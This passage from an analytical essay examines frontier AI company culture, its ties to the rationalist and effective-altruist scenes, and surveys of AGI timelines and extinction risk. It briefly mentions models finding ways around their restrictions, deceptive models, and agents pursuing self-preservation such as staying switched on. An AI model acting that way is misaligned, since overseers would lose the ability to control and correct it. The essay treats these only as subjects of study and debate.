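The scene is divided over how fast AI should advance. People who want faster progress, some of whom call themselves effective accelerationists, use "doomer" for anyone who would slow AI down, and Sun says it has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. She thinks this discourages young people from safety work, though less from technical safety research, which well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have helped make respectable. Rationalists and accelerationists can attend the same parties and know the same jargon, but each group defines itself partly against the other, and Fischer would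 have expected that friction to strengthen both.

Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, describes a much unhappier scene than Smith did. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (October 2026), he wrote that the "fear-greed complex" he had felt at the company was now everywhere in the Bay Area, along with rumours of huge funding rounds and gossip about who was close to power. He left for New Mexico after a two-week visit. Having already left the industry, he is likely to notice its worst side, but he and Sun both describe people who are anxious about money and about AI at the same time.

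Talk of existential risk used to be a useful sign that someone had spent time around rationalists. It is much less useful now, because a new engineer who worries about it may have picked up the worry from the news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and the post drew 159 million views. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called existential risk a former fringe obsession that everyone was suddenly talking about.

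### The "Ants" of Anthropic

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported on Anthropic's culture after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with it, including several current and former employees. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), staff call themselves Ants. Dario Amodei leads them through essays, long memos and twice-monthly company-wide talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post found that people at the company treated several of his beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude, the company's model, might be conscious.

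The communities only partly share those beliefs. Many effective altruists would at least take the one about Claude seriously. But Yudkowsky campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, which would make no sense if he thought it was inevitable, and rationalists disagree about whether competing with China makes the danger worse. So an employee can adopt Anthropic's outlook without becoming a rationalist, and rationalists who join the company may have to give up some of their own beliefs.

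The journalist Rowland Manthorpe spent some months attending Anthropic's events, reading its papers and talking to its technical staff. His *Notes on Anthropic* calls the company "ideological" rather than ethical, because it holds definite views on risk, geopolitics, labour markets and much else, and acts on them. His best evidence is an exchange with the Anthropic researcher Miles McCain. After an interview about AI misleading people, McCain mentioned a former professor who thought AI would greatly improve the quality of advice. Manthorpe told McCain he should have included that, and McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way." Most companies train their staff to sound positive, but McCain had left a hopeful remark out of an interview because it didn't fit. One remark can't show how common the habit is, but Manthorpe noticed the same reluctance elsewhere in the company.

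Vendrov's other essay, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), covers October 2022 to May 2023, when he had a junior job at the company. He wrote it more than three years later, gives only the gist of conversations, and warns that emotionally intense moments are over-represented. At lunch, someone said that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. There was an awkward pause and the subject changed. So even in an office of about forty people, staff had different reasons for being there, though the awkwardness suggests that worry about existential risk was the expected one.

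The founders were also setting norms about money. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and told him all the co-founders had done so. He agreed, unsure whether the job depended on it. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that staff weren't there to get rich and said he would prefer rice and beans.

Maintaining this culture among thousands of people takes work. Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the culture was good, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. The culture interview serves part of the same purpose before people join. Yet three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Money has probably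 made this harder. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calculated that at the first traded share price the average employee was worth $59 million on paper, and about 600 staff other than the founders had more than $100 million each. The shares have since fallen a long way, but it would still be hard to persuade staff to live frugally.

The boundary between Anthropic and the rest of the industry is fairly clear. Daniela Amodei told the audience at the share listing that some people call the company weird. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

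Anthropic's boundary with the safety movement is newer and more surprising, given who founded and funded the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Mowshowitz (2026), whose newsletter many rationalists read, is milder. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but thinks it is still inadequate. People still move from the safety movement to Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, and published his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). That someone in his position felt he should write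 at length about the move suggests that his old colleagues no longer saw it as routine.

Based on public evidence, Anthropic passes the tests of self-identification, norms, boundary and transmission. It is unclear whether its employees' friends are mostly other employees. The Post calls the culture tight-knit, but this is an impression that isn't based on a count of friendships.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

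OpenAI has had both shared rituals and internal factions. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Sutskever had led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party, and that Altman had called the company's factions "tribes" in a 2019 email. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in mid-2025 after about a year, later published his own account. The company grew from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there, and he thought its research, product and sales teams worked so differently that no one experience was typical. He saw plenty of safety work, mostly on practical harms such as abuse and self-harm, and less on AI seeking power. This is one engineer's view from a product team, but it fits a company where one group of staff among several shares the concerns of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

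Manthorpe sees OpenAI as a pragmatic organisation with a mission, and Anthropic as a mission that required building a company. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) likewise treats their rivalry as a clash of worldviews as well as interests.

At Meta, the researcher Tijmen Blankevoort complained in a farewell essay in 2025 that people in its generative AI group were afraid of losing their jobs and that hardly any believed in the mission. If he was right, the group failed the test of self-identification at that time. He wrote just as Meta was hiring the staff of its new superintelligence laboratory, who may feel differently. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote when he left in August 2025 that Musk had taught him to have "a maniacal sense of urgency". This is a norm about how hard to work, which people with any opinion of AI risk could follow. Farewell posts tend to be either bitter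 or flattering, as these two are.

First-hand accounts of Google DeepMind are scarcer, perhaps partly because of company press policies. Manthorpe says he spoke to more technical staff at Anthropic in a few months than he had in years through official channels at Google. A company whose employees talk freely to journalists will appear to have a stronger culture than one whose employees don't, even if the two differ little. Anthropic's lead on the five tests is probably real, but some of it reflects journalists' easier access to its staff.

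Staff also move among the companies. Coxon did pretraining research at two of them, and Vendrov chose Anthropic over a contract with a friend on OpenAI's governance team. This fits an occupational community, whose members keep their trade and many of their friends when they change employer. Researchers who train frontier models may well form such a community. The case for including the much larger number of staff who sell the models or keep the companies' accounts is weak, because their trades exist in every industry.

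### Do staff in London, Zurich and New York belong?

Manthorpe encountered much of Anthropic's culture in Britain. The company held a developer conference in London while its co-founder Jack Clark lectured in Oxford, and staff hosted a private event for policymakers in Westminster. A firm's culture can evidently spread abroad through its managers and messaging system, but a social scene is harder to reproduce there because it depends on thousands of like-minded people living close enough to attend the same parties.

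London may have enough people for a scene of its own. Google DeepMind has been there since 2010, and Oxford, where much of effective altruism began, is an hour away. But employees in London have also organised in ways that owe little to the rationalist or effective altruist communities. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to the sale of AI to militaries.

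The clearest ties among staff in Zurich come from work. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai left Google DeepMind together in late 2024 to start OpenAI's office in the city, and about six months later all three went to Meta. Journalists have written much less about staff in New York. Under Fischer's theory, a few hundred AI employees in a city full of bankers, lawyers and journalists would find many of their friends outside the industry, but nobody appears to have checked.

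### One bundle of ideologies?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in a 2024 paper in *First Monday* that these distinctions hide a common ideology. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward, in different ways, to people using technology to surpass their biology or spread through space.

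They say the seven movements share members, donors and a vision of a radically improved future, and that this vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism. In their view, the vision explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence when narrower systems would serve most practical needs. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, since engineers test a product against a defined purpose. They would rather see companies build systems with limited, well-specified uses.

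The historical part of this is well supported. Yudkowsky's institute, the Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first investor were connected, and several early figures were open transhumanists. Some of what Sun heard also fits, especially a conference guest's view that superintelligent machines are more deserving than humans. She also reports that many San Francisco researchers are excited by the idea of endless leisure, which she thinks most Americans don't want.

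The claim is much weaker as a description of present employees. Knowing where an idea came from doesn't reveal who holds it now, or why. Sun's researchers disagreed about politics and gave different reasons for doing their jobs, including fear of being poor. The thesis also puts people who want to stop AI in the same bundle as people who want to speed it up. Gebru and Torres reply that the two camps share the important premise, that general AI is possible and would decide humanity's future. Many in both camps do hold that premise, but by 2026 a great many people who have never heard of extropianism hold it too. Believing it therefore no longer shows that someone belongs to the bundle.

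James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the label works like a conspiracy theory and overlooks a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Hughes is defending his own movement, but the second point is fair. The engineering argument doesn't depend on the history, because if nobody can adequately test a general system, that is a reason for caution whatever its builders believe about the far future.

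### The charge that Anthropic is a cult

The label "cult" has become common. The Information ran a newsletter by Palazzolo headed *The Cult of Anthropic*, and d'Ancona used the word in the title of his column the week after the share listing. He argues that Anthropic presents hubris as morality, that people who are certain of their own goodness become reckless, and that brilliant young people with enormous power have drifted into "cult-like and even explicitly religious places".

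Critics can make a respectable case from public accounts that the company is like a cult. It has a revered leader who regularly tells staff about the future, an interview that screens for belief, and a mission with humanity's survival at stake. A former employee told the Post that colleagues saw themselves as the responsible ones, and so thought it responsible for them to acquire more power. An Anthropic hiring manager texted a candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Vendrov recalls feeling that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he decided he needed to work harder.

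Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The hiring manager was probably joking, and people in cults seldom joke about it to applicants they have rejected. Vendrov also wrote that the leadership was very responsive to criticism, and he left after less than a year. Manthorpe saw that the company let journalists wander around its developer conference and talk to researchers, which is roughly the opposite of what a secretive sect would do. He also thinks staff sincerely believe their own warnings, which answers the charge of cynical marketing but not the charge of fanaticism.

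In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) urges readers to avoid "doomerism", including thinking about AI risks in "a quasi-religious way", and criticises some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 for using language reminiscent of religion. But he also calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that will test who we are as a species. A leader's assurance that he isn't running a religion can't settle the question, and how the organisation treats its members is better evidence.

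### Why some small rationalist groups went wrong

One comparison is with the handful of small groups on the edges of the rationalist community that went badly wrong. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025), which draws on interviews with ten people associated with such groups and conversations with people who remembered the community's early years. The worst was the Zizians, whom Brennan connects with six violent deaths. Another was Leverage Research, where some teams came to blame demons for their quarrels. Brennan knew many of the interviewees personally, which made the interviews more candid but Brennan less detached.

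Brennan's explanation begins with the Sequences, which give readers the impression that they can learn to think better, fix their lives and help save the world. This appeals most to people in serious trouble. They find an ordinary community that can't transform them, and some then attach themselves to anyone who says he can. Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on a conclusion even when it is strange. This is useful when the conclusion is right, but the Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan's sources thought the group committed violence because its members really believed this.

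How the groups spent their time also mattered. The bad ones spent hours discussing their members' motives and feelings, often while living and working together and seeing few other people. One former member described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down. The better ones did things that could visibly fail. Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, learned to drive, got programming jobs and played games that tested how accurate their confidence was. The same contrast appeared within Leverage, where the team working on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal while teams devoted to psychological "debugging" did not.

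This explains why most of the wider community avoided the same outcome. Most rationalists have jobs, friends outside the community and no leader. Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building and spends time with people who disagree with him. Brennan also reports one interviewee's guess that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their failures are more interesting. Nobody can rule that out without a count of similar groups among, for example, yoga students or evangelical churches.

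Frontier companies differ from the bad groups in the ways Brennan thinks mattered most. Their models have to run, customers complain when they don't, and rivals publish competing results every few weeks. Their staff are mostly highly employable, whereas Brennan describes people who wanted to help with AI and couldn't get a job doing it. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who has known many members of such groups, told Brennan that people's experiences depend heavily on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. An engineer with several million dollars in shares is usually secure enough to do either, though anyone still waiting for shares to vest has a strong reason to keep quiet.

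One of Brennan's warnings does apply. Several interviewees said consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, was one of the riskier ideas to take seriously, because a large enough benefit can appear to justify almost anything. The former employee's remark about acquiring power responsibly is a corporate version of that reasoning. Such reasoning can do harm even without isolation or mistreatment, and a successful company with sane, sociable staff could take it further than any group house could.

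## How far do insiders' views differ from those of other AI researchers and the public?

Leaders of the AI safety field expect human-level AI much sooner than other AI experts do, and they tend to put the chance of catastrophe higher. They are closer to the public on whether to slow down, because most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Only part of the safety field works at the frontier companies, and no published survey seems to cover the companies' employees as a separate group. The evidence about employees' views comes mainly from open letters and public statements by a few of them.

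### When will human-level AI arrive?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, asked the people due to attend by what year there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers were using it. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out manual work.

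Other experts gave much later dates that spring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its definition of AGI covered only non-physical work. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it came.

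| Group | When asked | Event | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if it happens by 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
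| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the panel experts probably understates their disagreement. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which they gave an 80% chance. If that 80% is taken at face value, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. They were also forecasting an easier achievement, one that excluded physical jobs. However, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after it does.

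The last two rows show why such comparisons need caution. Both dates come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers, by the group AI Impacts, and the events are nearly the same. Changing the wording moved the median by 69 years, four times the gap between the safety leaders and the panel experts.

In another well-known survey, 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite this result as evidence that public debate misrepresents the field. But the AAAI published it in March 2025, and the companies have since made large gains, partly by training models to reason at length. The members may have been right about scaling alone, but their answer is a poor guide to what researchers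 expect now.

Even the newest forecasts of AI progress quickly become outdated. The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so all three dates now look too late. On the speed of progress, at least, recent events have favoured the people who expected it to be fast.

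### How likely is catastrophe?

The summit attendees gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, and some respondents were thinking partly of nuclear war. Others pointed out that extinction and disempowerment are very different. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, which need not make the future bad.

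Some company insiders have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and that Dario Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. All three have long histories in AI safety, so we can't assume that ordinary engineers share their estimates. But Geoffrey Hinton, who came to AI risk from academic neural-network research, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

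AI researchers in general give lower estimates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

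Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes complaints from several researchers that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that human-level AI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Critics also noted that some of AI Impacts' money came from EA funders. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers believe in existential risk. She said that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed and that she had written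 a long argument against expecting AI to destroy humanity. Her team had also invited more people and drawn on more conferences than before.

Dietterich is right that a question's assumptions affect the answers. Somebody who sees a 50% chance that human-level AI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of extinction if it does, should answer 10% when told to assume it will exist and 5% otherwise. Dropping the assumption could therefore halve a headline figure, but it would still leave widespread concern. Grace's better defence is that several versions of the question produced broadly similar answers, although the same team wrote them all.

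In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. The team concluded that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result. AI Impacts asked for probabilities, not the greatest worry, and a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about jobs. The 3.4% also depends on how the answers were categorised. Including alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment would add up to 8.6 percentage points, for a total of at most 12%, since one answer could fall into more than one category. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the researchers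 had answered before reasoning models appeared. More than three-quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations, so their answers reveal little about frontier companies.

Both surveys probably attracted people with strong opinions. About one in seven of the people AI Impacts invited took part, and O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%.

A survey that Bao and two co-authors published in October 2025 gives a more detailed picture. They questioned 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with members of the public, using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues report the results:

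| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expected both great benefits and great risks. Many people at Anthropic would say the same, so the two groups may differ in how large and how near they think the risks are. The scientists answered before the rapid progress of 2026, and some may have changed their minds.

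Rationalists disagree about this among themselves. By one rough analysis of the early 2025 reader survey for Scott Alexander's blog, 43% of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, but 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. The summit attendees, by contrast, worked on the subject professionally.

### Did the safety leaders' survey select for agreement?

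One critic of the summit survey argued that its organisers had polled an echo chamber. According to the critic, the organisers chose invitees partly for sharing the outlook common at Constellation and Trajan House, an Oxford building that houses EA organisations. The critic said they then gave attendees memos by central figures in that circle, asked for their opinions, and announced that the field's leaders agreed. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

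An organiser agreed that the guests leaned that way, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk, but thought the memos had little influence. Attendees had voted on which memos got the most attention, and many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed groups that didn't fit the description well, including Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic, who were more in favour of racing ahead.

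The criticism probably applies most to the answers about priorities. Some of the most popular memos stressed the danger that people would use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to prevent this. The group leaned very slightly towards less effort to prevent AI itself from taking over. Selection also biases the risk estimates upwards, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely become leaders in preventing it. The 25% is best read as the opinion of people already worried enough to work on the problem, though they disagreed a great deal about how large the risk is.

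### Should development slow down?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts when humanity should build AGI, and safety researchers and industry engineers gave noticeably different answers. Overall, 23% of the experts wanted it built as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. In industry, 36% chose "as fast as possible", while three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". But Field had only 18 industry respondents and ten safety researchers, so two or three people could have changed either result considerably.

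Expecting AGI doesn't necessarily make people cautious. In the University College London survey, the 51% of researchers who agreed that AGI was inevitable were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Few of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). The safety community is unusual in both expecting AGI soon and strongly fearing it.

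AI researchers' views may be moving towards those of the safety community. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is close to the 49% in Field's survey who wanted AGI never or not soon. The questions differ, so the two figures can't show how much opinion changed between the surveys.

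The American public also wants AI development to go more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. A September poll by CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. About two-thirds of respondents in a poll that month, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), saw a moderate risk that AI could do so. These polls came soon after Coxon's resignation, when existential risk was widely covered in the news, so some of the concern may fade.

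People can want a slowdown for different reasons. About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might vote for the same law as an alignment researcher without sharing any of the researcher's beliefs about superintelligence.

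The public also expects less benefit from AI than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Pew Research Center found a much wider gap on a similar question in 2024, with 56% of experts and 17% of the public expecting a positive effect. Many safety researchers share the experts' hopes for what AI could do, so they may differ from the public more on benefits than on speed.

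### What company employees have signed

Attempts to survey company staff have been narrow. A 2021 survey on existential risk reached people at OpenAI and DeepMind, but its organiser asked only for those who worked on long-term questions about AI, and did not require them to name their employer. Conjecture (2023), a small AI safety company in London, polled its own staff and got 23 replies. In May 2026 *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed surveying researchers at seven companies as a first step towards a pledge to walk out together if enough colleagues joined.

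The largest body of evidence is the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signers asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day it appeared and counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. All other companies together had 18, so very few can have come from SpaceXAI. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave a total of 1,324.

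Based on rough headcounts, between 10% and 27% of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, since the company had about 2,000 employees in February and 5,300 at the end of September. If it hired at a steady rate, the share was about 12%. At OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees in March and was growing, the share was at most 7%. Google and Meta employ so many people outside AI that a percentage would mean little. Anthropic's higher share fits its closer ties to the safety community, but most employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI didn't sign that day.

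The open letter is limited evidence of its signatories' opinions, because signing it carried little risk and the text is mild. Fortune (2026) notes that senior executives signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's view that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world has to pace it. Staff who signed were therefore mostly agreeing with their bosses. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Jacob Coxon, who resigned weeks later and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", signed the same text as his chief executive and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had earlier helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan.

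Not signing isn't good evidence of disagreement either. An employee may have been on holiday, or may dislike open letters or think the US government would handle the job badly. The signatories also include a recruiter, a labour economist and a government sales representative, so the list isn't a poll of researchers.

An earlier letter was riskier to sign. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic criticised the confidentiality agreements that kept staff from voicing concerns. Six of them, nearly half, withheld their names, according to The Hill. About a quarter of the first-day signers did so in 2026. By contrast, Time reported that the heads of all three companies had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2024 letter is better evidence that its signers were deeply worried, but 13 people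 are too few to represent thousands of staff.

Political donations are an even weaker guide to employees' views. Federal campaigns in the United States must ask for the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so a researcher could add up gifts by company. But foreign staff without permanent residence may not donate, most other employees don't, and those who do may care mainly about taxes or abortion. A few very large gifts can also dominate the totals. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. These gifts reflect one executive's opinion and a company decision rather than the views of employees in general.

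### Better information, selection or social influence?

Insiders might hold unusual opinions because they know more. They use models months before the public does and see failures that are never published. Another possible explanation is that people who already expect powerful and dangerous AI choose to work on it. A third is that new employees gradually adopt the opinions of colleagues and friends they respect. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, but one that followed the same people over time might.

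| Explanation | Recruits' views on joining | Views a year later | Who changes most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better information | Like other researchers' | Closer to insiders' | People who work with unreleased models |
| Selection | Already like insiders' | Much the same | No particular group |
| Social influence | Like other researchers' | Closer to insiders' | People whose teammates and friends hold those views |

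Suppose, with invented numbers, that other researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, and that recruits put it at 17% when they join and 20% a year later. Selection would account for 12 points of the 15-point gap, and the other three would have arisen after the recruits joined. To help explain those three points, a study could compare employees who had early access to new models with those who didn't, and teams that were more worried about AI risk with teams that were less worried. Also surveying people who had turned down job offers would help to separate the effect of working at the company from that of public news. The company would have to promise that managers would never see individual answers.

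Some of the little evidence that exists comes from Field's survey, which asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of these experts, 63% had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But it is just as plausible that worry leads people to read about AI safety, and friends in the field could both teach them the terms and make them worried.

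He also gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a short excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from working for a year with a model that keeps finding ways around its restrictions.

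Forecasts of AI's impact offer better evidence that information shapes people's views. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20, the superforecasters' by 0.39 and the public's by only 0.07. Improving models are the most likely cause, because superforecasters earn their reputation through accuracy on many subjects and have no obvious reason to adopt the safety community's opinions. But the changes are small, and the experts still expect AGI much later than the safety leaders do.

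Selection must explain much of why safety staff fear catastrophe more than outsiders do. Hubinger was writing about deceptive models in 2019, years before he could have seen Anthropic's unreleased systems, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016. It is unclear whether selection also matters for engineers and sales staff who joined in 2026, because nobody has published what they believed before they arrived or what they believe now.

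Companies could test whether inside information improves forecasts by asking staff and outside experts to predict the same measurable events a year ahead. If staff did consistently better, outsiders would have good reason to take their predictions of when AGI will arrive more seriously. The result would lend less support to their estimates of extinction risk, because someone can predict next year's models well and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of them.

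## Does the overlap narrow the range of views inside the companies?

The overlap probably narrows the range of assumptions that safety staff start from, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive and how badly things could go. It hasn't made them agree on what to do. People at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether to release their newest models, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Critics blame the communities for some silences that come from a company's reluctance to publish anything that could hurt it.

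### Why a hundred people can be worth three

A group's average estimate is often better than its members' own estimates because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If one engineer expects AGI ten years too early and another ten years too late, their average is right. But people who learned a subject from the same essays, teachers and friends are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging their answers helps much less. This can happen even when they are all very able.

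Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance s², the average of its square, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

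The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same size. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307 × s². Averaging the estimates of about 3.3 people with uncorrelated errors would be just as accurate.

| Correlation between errors | What 100 people are worth | What 1,000 people are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 independent people | 1,000 independent people |
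| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If each person's forecast typically misses by ten years, the average of 100 forecasts with unrelated errors would typically miss by one year. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would miss by about five and a half years, and adding 900 more people of the same kind would barely reduce the error.

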